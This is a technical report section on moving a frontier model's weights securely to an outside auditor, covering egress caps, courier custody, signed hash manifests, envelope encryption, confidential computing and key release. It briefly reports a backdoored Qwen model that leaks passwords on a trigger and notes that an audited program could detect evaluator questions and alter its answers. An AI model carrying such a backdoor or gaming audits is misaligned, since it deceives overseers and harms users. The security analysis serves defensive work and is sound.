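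Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has capped outgoing traffic from the secure systems that hold its model weights. That month it published a report on its ASL-3 protections, the security and misuse safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In the report, Anthropic calls the caps "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and singles them out, among more than 100 new security measures, as unusual and experimental.

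The report doesn't give the rate, perhaps because a thief could use it for planning. The limit was clearly not yet low enough, but Anthropic expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker deep inside its systems. Before setting the cap, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had already helped it to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also described the cap as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case those became necessary. These are the company's own statements, and without the rate outsiders cannot work out how long the cap would delay a theft.

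### A separate route for approved transfers

A cap slows an approved transfer as much as a theft. At 1 megabit per second, the auditor would wait half a year for the 2 TB, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Lifting the cap for half an hour would let the approved transfer finish, but it would also let everything else behind the cap leave at full speed, and a thief could take the 250 GB version in 200 seconds.

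An approved transfer therefore needs its own controlled route, while the cap on all other traffic stays in place. In the example, a separate physical connection runs from the encryption job to the outgoing transfer zone. It carries only encrypted files and opens only when two approvers have signed. It closes automatically after 2.1 TB, which allows for some repeated data but leaves too little room for a hidden 250 GB copy alongside the approved files.

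This route is the only fast way out, so the encryption job is a prime target for attackers. Someone who controlled the job could encrypt the weights with their own key and let the approved process deliver them to the zone. The developer should give the machine that runs the job no other task and allow it to run only software chosen in advance.

On the auditor's side the problem is simpler, because 2 TB has to come in while only answers and scores have to go out. The incoming link can be fast and the outgoing one very slow. At 0.1 megabits per second, the test machines could still send out about 3,000 tokens of text every second. Over a four-week audit, a thief who used the whole allowance day and night would get

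$$\frac{10^5 \times 28 \times 86{,}400}{8} \approx 3 \times 10^{10} \text{ bytes} = 30 \text{ GB}$$

or 12% of the 250 GB version. A total allowance of 5 GB for the audit would reduce that to 2%, and it would still leave room for over a billion tokens of text.

If software on the auditor's rented machines enforces the limit on outgoing traffic, an intruder who takes over those machines can switch it off. The cloud provider can instead set the limit in its own network equipment, where neither the auditor nor anyone who breaks into the auditor's account can change it, but the developer then has to trust the provider to keep it in place. A hardware cap would be stronger, if the provider agreed to install the device. In either case, the developer should test the limit before sending the weights by having the auditor try to send out harmless data faster than the cap allows. NIST's control against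 data theft also calls for regular tests.

The developer should write the cap on outgoing traffic into its agreement with the auditor and the provider. Anthropic's ASL-3 report requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls and lists several, including multifactor authentication, logical separation and audit logs. The list is not meant to be complete, but it omits limits on outgoing traffic, so a partner that worked only from the list could leave out the cap.

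### Sending the weights on drives

Under the SL5 draft, any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft leaves the choice of safeguards to each organisation. For the 2 TB, a sensible procedure would be:

1. *Prepare the drives.* Two of the developer's staff copy the encrypted files onto two new drives, one of them a spare, and read both back to confirm that the copies match the manifest.
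2. *Keep the keys away from the drives.* The decryption key stays with the custodians. No key, password or PIN travels in the parcel or with the courier.
3. *Seal and list.* The staff put each drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag and photograph it. They send the seal numbers and the drives' serial numbers to the auditor over the control channel.
4. *Record every handover.* Each person who takes the parcel signs for it, with the time, the place and the condition of the seals. The courier goes straight to the auditor and never leaves the parcel unattended.
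5. *Check before opening.* Two of the auditor's staff compare the seals and serial numbers with the list. If anything differs, they leave the drive unplugged and call the developer.
6. *Load in isolation.* They connect the drive to a computer in the incoming transfer zone that has no other connection, because a doctored drive can attack the machine it is plugged into. They then check the files against the manifest.
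7. *Release the key and clear up.* The custodians release the key to the test machines. The auditor's staff erase or destroy both drives and add this to the custody record.

Encryption keeps the weights secret while the drive is in transit. A broken seal is a useful warning, but an intact one is weak evidence that nobody has touched the drive, because a skilled attacker can open and reclose some seals without leaving a mark.

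The order of the steps also limits the damage if a parcel disappears. Nobody outside the developer has had the key at that point, so the custodians can destroy it and the developer can encrypt the weights again with a new key. The missing drive is then permanently unreadable, as long as the old key never leaked and the encryption holds.

Copying 2 TB takes 67 minutes at 500 megabytes per second, a realistic speed for a fast portable drive. Writing the files, reading them back and loading them at the other end takes three passes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. With a 24-hour journey, the total is a little over 27 hours, equivalent to a connection of about 160 megabits per second. Sending a drive is therefore faster than using any connection below that speed, and about 160 times faster than using the line capped at 1 megabit per second.

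| | Link at 10 Gbit/s | Drives with a 24-hour journey |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one 2 TB model | 27 minutes | About 27 hours |
| Time for 20 versions (40 TB) | 9 hours | About 27 hours, if staff copy 20 drives at once |
| Attack from a distance | Possible against the equipment at either end | No link to attack during the journey |
| Attack in person | Tapping the line yields encrypted data | Stealing the drive yields encrypted data; swapping it may endanger the receiving computer |
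| If the transfer fails | Resume within minutes | Use the spare, or lose another day |
| What may be left behind | A connection that nobody closed | A drive that nobody erased |

Once the auditor's machines have the key, the weights are equally exposed however they arrived. A tamper-proof hardware module might change that. A developer could in principle ship its model inside the module, and the auditor could run the model without being able to copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks such a module eighth among the ten most important priorities, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. The module still has to be developed, and several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, a security company that would benefit from some of the paper's recommendations.

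For the 2 TB example, the link is the better choice. The developer is defending against organised criminals and insiders, the files are encrypted before they leave, and the two transfer zones keep outsiders away from the readable weights. Drives would add a day and several more people to the transfer without stopping any attack that these measures don't already stop. The extra day would be worth it if the auditor's machines had no outside connection, or if the developer expected a state to attack the equipment at either end of the link.

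## Packaging, sending and checking the files

After choosing the link, the developer has to get 2 TB to the auditor complete, unaltered and unread by anyone on the way. Most of the work happens before the transfer starts. If the developer freezes the version it is sending, records a hash of every part and encrypts everything, the files can safely cross equipment that neither side fully trusts.

### From freeze to receipt

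The running example takes ten steps:

1. *Freeze the version.* The model team copies the weights, and the small configuration files that a machine needs to run them, into a read-only folder with a version number.
2. *Split.* The team's software divides the contents into chunks of 64 MB.
3. *Hash.* It computes a 32-byte hash of each chunk.
4. *Sign.* The team signs the list of hashes together with the version number, the date and the auditor's name. This is the first part of the manifest.
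5. *Encrypt.* The encryption job encrypts every chunk separately. It then hashes the encrypted chunks and signs that second list, which completes the manifest.
6. *Send.* After the two approvers have signed, the outgoing store sends the encrypted chunks over the approved route.
7. *Resume.* If the connection breaks, the receiving store reports which chunks it has, and the outgoing store sends the rest.
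8. *Verify.* The auditor's staff check both signatures and compare each encrypted chunk with the second list. If everything matches, they sign the receipt that the custodians need before they release the key.
9. *Decrypt.* The test machines decrypt the chunks and compare them with the first list.
10. *Record.* The auditor signs a final receipt with the hash of the manifest, the time and the machines that now hold a readable copy. Both organisations keep it.

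The two lists detect different faults. The second list lets the auditor's store check the encrypted chunks, which are all it can check without a key. The first list protects against a compromised encryption job. An intruder who controlled that job could encrypt a different model and sign a list that matched the encrypted chunks, but the decrypted chunks would not match the hashes that the model team signed.

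Splitting the files into chunks lets an interrupted transfer resume without starting again. At 10 gigabits per second, a chunk takes about a twentieth of a second to send, so a broken connection means resending a few chunks at most. The approved route closes after 2.1 TB, and a transfer that failed at 90% and restarted from the beginning would need 3.8 TB in total. The 100 GB to spare within the limit is enough to resend about 1,560 chunks.

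The 64 MB chunk size is a compromise. With 1 MB chunks, each list would grow to 64 MB. With 1 GB chunks, it would shrink to 64 KB, but the sender would have to resend 1 GB for every damaged chunk.

### Envelope encryption

The encryption job generates a random 256-bit *data key* for this transfer and encrypts the chunks with it. The job then uses the custodians' *master key* only to encrypt, or *wrap*, the data key. The wrapped data key can travel with the files.

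The master key works best as a key pair. The job encrypts the data key with the public key, and the custodians hold shares of the private key. After two custodians combine their shares, the protected hardware decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it for the auditor's machines. The auditor receives only the data key for that transfer, which can't decrypt any other transfer.

With this arrangement, a developer that replaces its master key has to rewrap only the data keys, and the 2 TB can stay as they are. Rewrapping doesn't protect the files if somebody has already copied their data key. The developer could also give a second auditor the same encrypted files by wrapping the data key once more, but a leak by either auditor would then expose both copies. Using a fresh data key for each recipient is safer and takes only some extra computing time.

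The usual cipher for the chunks is AES-GCM, which adds a 16-byte tag to each one. Decryption fails if the chunk and the tag don't match, so the cipher detects tampering as well as hiding the contents. A single AES-GCM message can hold only about 69 GB, so the developer would have to split the 2 TB even over a perfect connection. Each chunk also needs its own starting value. If the software reuses a value with the same key, an attacker can learn how the two chunks differ and may be able to forge others. The software can avoid this by numbering the chunks and deriving each starting value from the chunk's number.

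### Checking one chunk out of 31,250

Each list of hashes is small compared with the model:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{64 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes}} = 31{,}250 \text{ chunks}$$

$$31{,}250 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 10^{6} \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ MB}$$

The signature covers the whole list, so a machine that wants to check a single chunk still needs all 31,250 hashes. A *hash tree*, which Ralph Merkle invented in the late 1970s, removes that need. The software hashes the chunk hashes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, remains. With four chunks whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$:

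$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

The developer signs only the root. A machine that receives chunk 3 computes $h_3$ itself and needs two more hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. It computes $h_{34}$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then computes the root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ and compares it with the signed one. An attacker who alters the chunk would have to find other values that produce the same root, which isn't feasible with a sound hash function.

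A machine needs one further hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. Since

$$2^{14} = 16{,}384 < 31{,}250 \le 32{,}768 = 2^{15}$$

the tree for the 2 TB has 15 levels. Fifteen hashes, or 480 bytes, are enough to check any chunk.

An auditor who receives every chunk gains little from a hash tree, because the full list of hashes takes less than a millisecond to send. A tree is more useful when a machine checks small blocks of the model each time it reads them from disk. Splitting the model into 4,000-byte blocks gives 500 million blocks, and a flat list of their hashes would take up 16 GB. With a tree, the machine needs 29 hashes, or 928 bytes, to check each block.

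RAND's list of controls includes having developers regularly verify weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. These methods are not interchangeable, because a simple checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its checksum.

### Altered originals, old versions and stolen keys

A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged. If the auditor has the right public key, a valid signature shows that someone with the developer's signing key approved the file. The public key should come from the audit agreement, because a key sent with the files could belong to someone who replaced them.

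Hashes and signatures don't show whether somebody altered the model before the developer signed it. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only a public dataset and a rented chip. According to Help Net Security, the altered model, working as a coding assistant, gave away a software project's passwords and keys when its trigger appeared. If an insider made such a change during training, every later hash and signature would still be valid. The developer has to prevent this by controlling who can write to the weights before the freeze.

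An attacker can also send an older version of the model. Its signature is still genuine, so software that checks only signatures will accept it. The older version may have a weakness that the developer has since repaired, or the auditor may reach conclusions about the wrong model. The version number and date in the manifest help only if someone compares them with the request. In the example, the approvers sign the hash of one manifest. The auditor should get that approval over the control channel and check that the manifest it received has the same hash.

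These measures don't stop a dishonest developer from signing any model it likes, but a developer that commits to a hash before the audit cannot switch models after seeing the auditor's questions.

A thief with the signing key can make an altered model look genuine. The thief can also put any date on a manifest, so after the theft is discovered, nobody can tell from the signatures alone which ones were made before it. Keeping the key in hardware that signs files but never reveals the key makes theft harder. Requiring two signatures made with separately held keys also helps.

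*Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source project Sigstore, recommends signing models without a permanent key. The training software proves its identity and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log that others can monitor, so a rogue insider cannot secretly sign a model in the company's name. The log also establishes the order of the signatures. However, an intruder who takes over the training software's account can still get a certificate, and this will be noticed only if somebody checks the log. A developer that doesn't want a public record of its signatures for an unreleased model could run a private log and give the auditor access.

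### Signing standards and the October 2026 guidance

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation launched OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common standard for signing models. OpenSSF (2025) lists contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others. OMS works with models of any format and size, and a developer can sign with Sigstore, its own certificate or an ordinary key pair. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the signed manifest, which lists every file's path and hash. For the 2 TB, the developer could add its 1 MB list of chunk hashes to the folder before signing, so that the OMS signature covers the chunks too.

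NVIDIA adopted OMS early and has signed all its own models in NGC, its public catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has also integrated OMS. The signing library was still labelled "alpha" in version 1.1.1, from October 2025, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). NGC and Kaggle offer models for public download, but in a private transfer the manifest should also name the recipient, so that nobody can present files meant for one auditor as a delivery to another.

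Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on open-weight models, introduced on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), combines a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. The taxonomy has five categories and 30 more specific types of risk. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing it and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. They also advise watching for new variants and for changes to the sites that distribute the model.

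Recording the risk is sensible advice for a company that wants to use an unsigned public model, because it may have no way to get a signature. In an audit, the developer is a party and can always sign, so a missing signature should stop the transfer.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that the two companies and their partners launched on 1 December. The tools measure weaknesses in a model and help developers reduce them through further training. They would be useful after a transfer, once the auditor knows that it has the right file.

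### Files that run code when opened

A signed and correctly delivered file can still run malicious code on the machine that opens it. Many older model files use *Pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and an instruction can call almost any function, including one that deletes files or opens a network connection. Help Net Security reports that F5 Labs found attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files this way. F5 Labs also warns that scans by model-hosting sites do not guarantee safety.

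Hugging Face created the *Safetensors* format in response to this problem. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains its structure. A header lists the name, shape, data type and position of each *tensor* (one block of the model's numbers), and the rest of the file contains the numbers themselves. The format has no place for instructions. Software can also read the header first and load only the tensors it needs, which matters with very large models.

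A folder with weights in Safetensors can still be unsafe, because the program that reads the file can have bugs and developers often supply separate Python code that defines the model's architecture. Auditors need that code to run an unusual model, so they should read it before the key arrives and refuse any program not on the manifest. If the weights are in Pickle, the developer should convert them before step 1. Converting them later would change every hash, and the auditor would have to trust whoever did the conversion.

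Code that runs when a file is loaded is especially dangerous in an audit, because the machine holds readable weights and may also hold the auditor's test questions.

### What each transfer service can read

Web traffic, email and most file transfers use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts a connection between two machines. If a developer sends files to an auditor through a relay, there are two connections. The relay decrypts the files from the first connection and encrypts them again for the second, so it can read them in between. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that TLS also protects a model from tampering only until the encrypted connection ends. The draft is one author's proposal, not a standard, but this property of TLS is undisputed.

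The relay matters only for some methods of transfer. A *managed file-transfer product* is a server that accepts files from one organisation and holds them for another to collect. It manages accounts and permissions and records each delivery. A *cloud storage copy* moves files from one customer's storage account to another's within the same provider. In a *direct transfer*, the sender's machine connects to the recipient's, and no server in between handles the contents.

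| Method | What its operator can read in ordinary use | What its operator can read if the developer encrypts first | Where an attacker would aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed file-transfer product | Everything, even if the server encrypts its disks, because it also has the keys | File names, sizes, times and the parties' accounts | A server that is open to the internet and serves many organisations |
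| Cloud storage copy | Everything, because the storage service decrypts files to deliver them | The same kind of information | Credentials, links and permissions that are too broad |
| Direct encrypted transfer | Addresses, timing and volume, as seen by the network's operator | Addresses, timing and volume | The machines at the two ends |

Cloud customers can often supply or control the encryption key for their storage, which lets them cut off access. But the provider's service usually still handles the decrypted file when someone requests it.

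A direct transfer exposes the files least, but it still involves the cloud provider in the running example, because the auditor receives and stores the files on rented machines. The developer therefore needs to encrypt the files itself, whichever of the three methods it uses.

#### The MOVEit breach

The attack on MOVEit Transfer, a managed file-transfer product from Progress Software, shows what can happen when a relay can read the files. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, dates the start of the attack to 27 May 2023. The criminal group Cl0p found a flaw, unknown to the manufacturer, that let it send database commands through MOVEit's web page. It used the flaw to install a *web shell*, a small program that runs commands sent over the web. The web shell could list and download files, create administrator accounts and retrieve the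 key to a customer's connected storage on Microsoft's cloud.

The MOVEit thefts affected more than 2,700 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Progress Tells ShareFile Customers to Shut Down Storage Zone Controllers* (2026). Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023) notes that MOVEit encrypted its stored files on disk. But in the vast majority of the cases that Kroll, an investigation firm, worked on, the thieves created an account or session for themselves, and MOVEit delivered the files as it would to any user. In about 5% of cases, a web shell fetched the encryption keys from MOVEit's own software and decrypted the files directly.

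Either way, the encryption didn't protect the files because the server could decrypt them. If the senders had encrypted their files before uploading them and kept the keys off the server, the thieves would have got only unreadable data and a list of who was sending files to whom. They could still have deleted or replaced files, but recipients could have detected this by checking a signed manifest.

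The attack was also too fast to stop by hand. In two cases Kroll describes, the thieves began preparing the theft less than 15 minutes after breaking in, and the copying continued for hours. The direct decryption method left no entries in MOVEit's logs unless the customer had turned on additional logging. CISA warns that the thieves' accounts survive if a victim rebuilds the web server but keeps the old database.

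#### Later cases

CISA's advisory attributes earlier campaigns to the group behind the MOVEit attack, against Accellion's file-transfer devices in 2020 and 2021 and against GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product, in early 2023. The group claimed to have hit about 130 victims through GoAnywhere in ten days. In December 2024 it claimed to have stolen data through three products from the company Cleo. Gülen (2024), in *Clop ransomware just made your file transfers a security minefield*, reports that CISA confirmed that criminals had exploited a flaw in Cleo's software, although the claim about the thefts comes from the group itself.

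Team Cymru's *Cl0p Til you Drop* counts ten campaigns by the Cl0p group in six years, six of which targeted products for transferring or sharing files. These servers are a sensible target for a thief because they have to accept outside connections and organisations use them for files they consider worth sending.

In July 2026 Progress told customers of another product, ShareFile, to shut down the servers where they stored their own files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Progress Restores ShareFile Storage Zones Access After Security Warning* reports that the company found a serious flaw and restored service after four days. Progress said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' accounts or data, so this appears, from the outside, to have been a near miss. Encrypting files in advance would not have kept the service running, so an audit that depends on one transfer service needs a backup.

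For the 2 TB, a direct transfer between the two stores is the best of the three methods. It avoids a server that many criminals already know how to attack, and it fits the coordinator's role of giving orders without handling the data. A managed product would mainly add convenient accounts and delivery records, which the approval process and signed receipts already provide.

### CryptoTensors

Chunk encryption protects the files until somebody decrypts them, usually all at once. *CryptoTensors*, which Zhu and colleagues at Huawei and two Chinese universities published in December 2025, builds the encryption into the model file. It extends the Safetensors format, so existing software can load the model with few changes.

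Each tensor has its own data key, and a master key wraps all the data keys, as in the envelope encryption described above. The file's header contains the wrapped keys, the tags that reveal tampering, the address from which to get the master key, and the conditions for using the model. A digital signature protects the header. To load the model, the software goes through four steps:

1. It checks the header's signature.
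2. It checks whether the machine meets the *local* conditions in the file.
3. It sends the header and evidence about the machine to a *key broker*, a service that holds the master key and applies the file's *remote* conditions.
4. If the broker releases the master key, the software decrypts each tensor when the model first needs it.

Zhu and colleagues tested a prototype on six models from the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest, which has 707 tensors:

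| Measure | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Additional file size | – | 178 KB |
| Time to save the file (PyTorch) | 77 s | 150 s |
| Time to load it in Transformers | 21 s | 108 s |
| Time to load it in vLLM | 7.6 s | 112 s |
| Speed of answers in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Encryption hardly slows the model once it is running, because the software decrypts each tensor only once. Loading is much slower. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the six encrypted models took between 6 and 20 times as long to load as the unencrypted ones. The paper's text gives an average of about 8 times, but the measurements it reports average about 13.

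Decryption causes only a small part of that delay. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one large tensor, decryption took 0.055 of 0.41 seconds, and the prototype spent nearly all the rest copying data and passing it to Python. A better program could probably save much of this time. If loading time grows in proportion to size, the one-trillion-parameter model would take about an hour to load on a similar machine. That could be acceptable for an audit that loads the model once, but it is too slow for a public service that restarts machines all day.

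The format can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting just the private or fine-tuned parts, arguing that a small share of a model's parameters accounts for most of its performance. That may suit a company that has adapted a public model. But they chose the tensors for this test at random and did not try to rebuild a model from the unencrypted ones. For a wholly private model, encrypting only 10% would leave 1.8 TB for anyone to copy. The format also adds tamper-detection tags only to the encrypted tensors, so someone could alter the others without invalidating the header's signature.

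Even full encryption leaves the header readable, including the names and shapes of all the tensors, which together reveal much of the architecture. The developer may want to keep that secret. The local conditions are also weak protection, because a user with the master key can change the loading software to ignore them. The remote conditions are stronger, but Zhu and colleagues assume that the key broker is trustworthy and do not study its security or the delivery of keys. They plan to demonstrate the connection to such a broker in future work. After decryption, the weights are readable in memory and need protection in use.

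The Weight Custody Manifest, a more recent open standard proposed by the company OPAQUE, ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, cautions that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

Chunk encryption is enough to protect the 2 TB in transit, and it also hides the header. CryptoTensors could be useful inside that layer, because the model would stay encrypted on the auditor's disks and the test machines would decrypt it only as they loaded it. The developer would first have to test the format, with a working key broker, on a model about 30 times larger than any Zhu and colleagues tried.

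## Releasing decryption keys only to verified machines

After a successful transfer, the auditor's store holds 2 TB of genuine weights that nobody there can read. The auditor can't test the weights while they are encrypted, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The key therefore has to reach the rented machines, which the cloud provider controls. On an ordinary server, the provider's *hypervisor*, the software that divides one computer among several customers, can read everything in a customer's memory, including the key and the decrypted weights.

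The usual method is confidential computing, in which the developer releases the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and only after the hardware has signed a statement about the software inside it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security. The developer has to trust the provider much less, but still depends on the chip makers, the program that handles the weights, and whoever decides which programs may have the key.

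### Protected memory

A TEE can cover a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both do this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protection works. When the virtual machine starts, the processor creates a new key inside the chip and uses it to encrypt everything the machine keeps in memory. No software, including the hypervisor, can read the key, and the chip destroys it when the machine stops.

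Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own confidential mode, with encrypted connections, no debugging and a signed attestation. Alternatively, an ordinary GPU can be attached to the processor's TEE, but data then cross the connection unencrypted, and they warn that this is "not airtight". The 2 TB model needs GPUs with a confidential mode.

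According to Jain and colleagues, GPU memory holds the weights in readable form even in that mode. Access rules keep other software out, but someone who physically probed the memory could still read the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights there as encrypted, but the study measured speed and did not check security. Jain and colleagues also give a good technical reason for their account: the GPU rereads the weights for each pass through the model, and decrypting them every time would be very slow.

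### From start-up to key

In the running example, the key service is the developer's protected hardware, which combines the custodians' key shares. The release takes eight steps:

1. *Approve the software.* The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the model. They record its *measurement*, a set of hashes that covers the program and the layers beneath it, and put this on an approved list.
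2. *Start and measure.* The rented machine starts in confidential mode. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program.
3. *Create a key pair.* The TEE generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. *Ask for evidence.* The key service sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
5. *Sign.* The processor signs a report with the measurements, the random number and the temporary public key. The GPUs sign reports on their own state.
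6. *Compare.* The key service traces the signatures back to the chip makers' certificates, rejects outdated firmware and compares the measurements with the approved list.
7. *Release.* If everything matches and two custodians agree, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it.
8. *Decrypt.* The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the chunks in protected memory and loads the model onto the GPUs over the encrypted connection.

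The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, and the signature over the public key prevents them from attaching their own key to a genuine machine's report.

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, but it can't show that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out. The measurement is also taken at start-up, so if the approved software lets an administrator log in later and change it, a machine that passed the check can still leak the weights. Trask and colleagues therefore call for an operating system with remote login disabled and programs with little or no ability to send messages out.

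### Who controls the approved list

Anyone who can change the policy for releasing decryption keys can in effect read the model without breaking the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who gains control of a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage and changes one policy in the key service so that their own account can decrypt them, with no need for a trusted execution environment.

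The paper considers three places for the key service:

- *The cloud provider's own service, in the developer's account.* This is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can check attestations themselves. But the provider runs the service and could bypass its policies, which defeats the purpose if the developer doesn't trust the provider.
- *A service on the developer's own machines.* The provider can't change its policy. The developer has to build it securely, protect the connection and check attestations correctly, all of which are easy to get wrong.
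- *A service inside the TEE itself.* The key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service has to stay switched on to keep its keys.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring the third option at SL4 and SL5. The running example uses the second option, which suits a developer defending mainly against criminals and insiders.

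Hosting a public model and running an audit call for different arrangements. The right-hand column shows what the example would use.

| | Cloud provider hosts the model for customers | Auditor tests the model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the key service | Often the provider, because machines restart at all hours | The developer, outside that provider's cloud |
| Who approves the software | The developer and the provider; customers can check it if the source is public | The developer and the auditor |
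| Who can change the list | The developer's cloud administrators and, technically, the provider | Two custodians together, with the auditor's signature |
| When the key goes out | Automatically, at every restart | A few times, at agreed hours |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. A four-week audit can easily adopt this stricter control because it rarely needs the key, though it would be awkward for a public service.

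If the parties discover a flaw in an approved program and replace it, they also have to remove the old version's measurement from the list at once. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to reach the weights. The paper calls this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the duties among more parties. NVIDIA wrote it for companies that run a supplier's model on their own data, so the second column adapts it to the audit.

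| NVIDIA's party | In the 2 TB example | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer | Defining the approved software | The data owner's systems, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | The auditor | Deciding which data go in and what the logs keep | Readable weights, keys and model internals |
| Platform operator | The cloud provider | Keeping the machines running and starting them correctly | Readable weights, keys and decrypted memory |
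| Confidential-computing software provider | The supplier of the start-up and attestation software | Accurate measurements and timely patches | The model's keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | The developer's custodians | Enforcing the policy and recording each release | Control of the machines |

Most of this carries over well, especially the rule that whoever releases keys should not also run the machines. The auditor's role is the exception. An auditor with white-box access needs to study the model's internals, which NVIDIA's data owner never sees, so the approved program has to let the auditor study them without being able to copy them.

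NVIDIA also states that its design does not protect against some threats, including a malicious software image from the model provider, a dishonest or compromised key-release administrator, and an application that logs the data it handles. The platform operator can always switch the machine off or block its network, so a hostile cloud provider in the example could delay the audit, but it would have to break the hardware protection to steal the model.

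### Reviewing the program that gets the key

If the approved program has a line that writes the decrypted weights to an outside disk, the weights will leak even though every part of the scheme works. The processor measures the program accurately, the measurement matches the list, and the key service releases the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that every party must be able to audit the program's source code. They recommend a small, generic program that loads and runs a model and whose code contains no secrets. The developer can then show the code to others without revealing anything confidential, and the same reviewed program can run many models.

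NVIDIA says the parties can usually rely on signed software, approved network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code, though a high-assurance system may need a source review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's stricter rule is better for this audit because the auditor asked for a copy after finding reason to doubt the developer's machines. A developer who wrote the program alone could design it to detect the auditor's questions and change the answers, so moving the 2 TB would not settle the doubt, while if the auditor alone wrote it, the developer could not rule out theft.

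The machine runs a compiled version of the source, so reading the source is not enough. Whoever compiles the program, or an intruder in the build system, could add something that isn't in the source. The best remedy is a *reproducible build*, a process that always produces exactly the same file from the same source. The developer and the auditor each build the program and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither has added anything. Without a reproducible build, they can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this is slower and less certain.

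The build also brings in other people's code, such as the Python interpreter and the libraries that run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. They cite a 2016 conference talk on SGX, Intel's earlier TEE technology. The talk showed that developers downloaded a set of build tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have altered the tools and, through them, every program built with them.

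If an auditor changes the test code every day, the parties need a new approval every day, because every change to the measured program produces a new measurement. They can instead approve a fixed program that holds the weights and let the auditor send it short test scripts, but they must limit what those scripts can do. Trask and colleagues propose a similar restriction for code that one side wants to hide from the other. In their proposal, software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data over a network.

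This blocks the obvious routes out, but a script can still hide weights in a legitimate result, for example by reading a block of parameters and reporting them as test scores. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes the general problem, in which an attacker combines operations that are individually harmless, and notes that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The 5 GB limit on outgoing data still caps such a theft at 0.25% of the 2 TB.

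### The cost in speed

Confidential mode used to be considered slow. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that put the added delay at roughly 10–20%. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, running each test with confidential mode on and off.

| Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with updated software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
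| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with short answers (256 tokens) | About 14% |
| One GPU, with standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

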